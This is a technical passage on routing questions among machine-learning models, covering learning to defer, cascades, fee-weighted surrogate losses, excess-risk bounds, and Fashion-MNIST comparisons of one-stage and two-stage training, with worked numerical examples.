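Mao and colleagues argue that two-stage training suits large pretrained models because retraining one together with a router can take weeks or months. If a company sells access to its model without releasing the weights, customers cannot retrain it, but they can record its answers and train a small router on them. The fee β_j is then the price of running model j. Mao and colleagues describe how a system can pass uncertain questions to a more accurate model to reduce false answers, or answer easy questions with a small model to save money.

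Sometimes a threshold on the small model's confidence is enough. If the large model's accuracy depends only on that confidence, and its advantage shrinks as the confidence rises, then the advantage exceeds the fee on exactly the questions below some level of confidence. The threshold fails when the large model helps most on questions other than those the small model is least sure about. Suppose half of the questions are ambiguous, and both models get 50% of them right. The other half are clear, and the small model gets 70% of them right and the large model 95%. With a fee of 0.1, the best system sends only the clear questions to the large model, at an average cost of 0.325. A threshold sends the ambiguous questions first, so the best it can do is send every question, at a cost of 0.375. A specialist model causes the same problem, because its advantage depends on the subject of the question.

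Liu and colleagues, in their paper on adaptive inference, argue that training the models separately wastes data, because each one learns from all inputs although the router may send it only a few. They cite Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), who found that this mismatch can lead to worse systems. Liu and colleagues use hinge losses to train the classifiers and the router together, for two kinds of system. A flat router picks one model from the input alone. A cascade calls the models in order of increasing cost and decides after each answer whether to stop, and its total cost includes every model it has called.

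A cascade can be worth its accumulated fees because each answer helps decide whether to call another model. Suppose an error costs 1 and, on some question, a free small model is wrong 30% of the time, a medium model costs 0.05, and a large one costs 0.15 and is wrong 5% of the time. The medium model's answer turns out to have a 5% chance of being wrong half of the time and a 40% chance otherwise. The expected cost is 0.30 for the small model alone, 0.05 + 0.225 = 0.275 for the medium one, and 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 for the large one. A cascade that calls the medium model, then the large one only after a doubtful answer, costs 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.175. The first decision in a cascade therefore has to take into account the best way of continuing.

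For T models and K classes, Liu and colleagues prove that the excess risk is at most T(K − 1) times the excess surrogate risk for a flat router, and 2^{T−1}(K − 1) times for a cascade. With ten models and five classes, these factors are 40 and 2,048. They show that the factor for cascades cannot be lower in general, but in the worst cases the deferral probabilities are about 1/2 at every stage. If each probability is at least 0.4 away from 1/2, the factor falls from 2,048 to about 10.

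In their experiment with language models, Liu and colleagues kept the models frozen. They trained a router together with small classifiers that used numerical representations of the answers from LLaMA models with 1, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, higher fees sent more questions to the smallest model, including harder ones, and its accuracy fell. The larger models stayed above 90% accuracy on the questions they received. Liu and colleagues report that joint training gave a lower total cost than separate training in their tests. However, full joint training can require a lot of computation, and their theory does not cover fine-tuning the language models.

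Liu and colleagues also found that the router needs more labelled data than the classifiers. They therefore adjust a trained flat router using unlabelled inputs. They take the strongest classifier's predictions as provisional labels and use a small labelled sample to correct the bias in those labels. The system switches to another model only if a confidence interval shows that this would not raise the cost. On synthetic data with 2,000 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled examples, the adjustment fixed 10.65% of routing decisions and made 1.45% worse.

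Fees complicate training as well as use, because they can make the training weights negative. In their 2026 work on buying advice for experts, Montreuil and colleagues keep every expert fixed and train only the router. They avoid negative weights by weighting expert j by C₀ − c_j, where C₀ is an upper limit on the total cost. The excess risk is then at most 2√(C₀t), where t is the excess surrogate risk. With C₀ = 1.2 and t = 0.01, the bound is about 0.22.

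Training a router requires knowing what each paid option would have done, and buying every source of advice for every training record may cost too much. The standard remedy is to buy each source for a random share ρ of the records and weight those records by 1/ρ. Montreuil and colleagues show that this estimate can be very noisy. Suppose an option is wrong 20% of the time, its fees add up to 0.2, C is 2 and ρ is 1/4. The variance of its estimated cost is then 52 times as large as with complete records. Most of this extra variance comes from the random number of purchases and would remain even if the option never made a mistake. Montreuil and colleagues reduce the noise by learning each option's errors relative to those of an expert whose unaided answer is available on every record. In tests on fact-checking and on buying sensitive features, their method had the lowest average loss at every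 fee when it had complete records.

Training one score to choose the expert and another to choose the advice, then multiplying the two losses, can also select the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert costs 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. With exponential losses, each expert's lowest advice loss is 2√(uv), where u and v are the expert's two costs. This gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so training selects the second. The first expert's high cost with advice raises its loss, even though the system would never use that option.

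### One stage or two on the same data

Montreuil and colleagues also compared training schedules on Fashion-MNIST, with the same pools of simulated specialists as in their comparison with cross-entropy. Each specialist was right on 90% of images from their own classes and 10% of others. Their decoupled loss suits such a comparison because its class part and its expert part share no terms. They trained it in one stage with a shared network, in one stage with two separate networks, and in two stages, with the classifier frozen before the expert network began training. The shared network had about as many parameters as the two separate ones together. A fourth system used the same frozen classifier with a router trained on a loss from *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (2024). The figures are average accuracies over four runs:

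| Training | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, shared network | 0.9593 | 0.9585 | 0.9585 |
| One stage, separate networks | 0.9546 | 0.9548 | 0.9557 |
| Two stages, separate networks | 0.9551 | 0.9546 | 0.9550 |
| Two stages, 2024 router loss | 0.9036 | 0.9107 | 0.9118 |

With separate networks, the schedule changed accuracy by less than 0.001. This is expected, because if the two networks share no parameters, the total loss is the sum of two independent losses, so minimising them one after the other gives the same solutions as minimising them together. The result does not show that freezing a classifier is harmless in general, because under this loss the classifier never adapts to the experts, even when the two networks are trained together. In the scanner example, the decoupled loss would produce the same poor linear classifier on either schedule.

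The shared network was 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points better than the separate networks trained in one stage. Montreuil and colleagues attribute this to learning features jointly. Part of the gain could come from size, since each separate network was narrower than the shared one. A hospital that already has a large trained classifier would not have to use a narrower one.

The fourth system was slightly less accurate than its own frozen classifier, which was right on 91.2% to 91.3% of images, so its router gained nothing by deferring. The decoupled router added about 4 points to the same classifier. The 2024 loss weights each option by the total cost of all the others, which makes the options look alike when there are many of them. Take a photograph of a shirt, and suppose the classifier is right on 80% of such images. Three of the eight specialists know shirts. At the minimum of each loss,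 the router's values are:

| Option | Chance of being right | Decoupled loss | 2023 two-stage loss | 2024 router loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| Each shirt specialist | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.123 |
| Each other specialist | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.103 |

All three losses put the options in the right order, but under the 2024 loss an expert who is nearly always right scores only 0.02 above one who is nearly always wrong, so small training errors can reverse the ranking. Montreuil and colleagues did not run the 2023 loss, and they used their own method's optimiser settings for the 2024 loss without tuning it separately. Better settings might have closed part of the gap.
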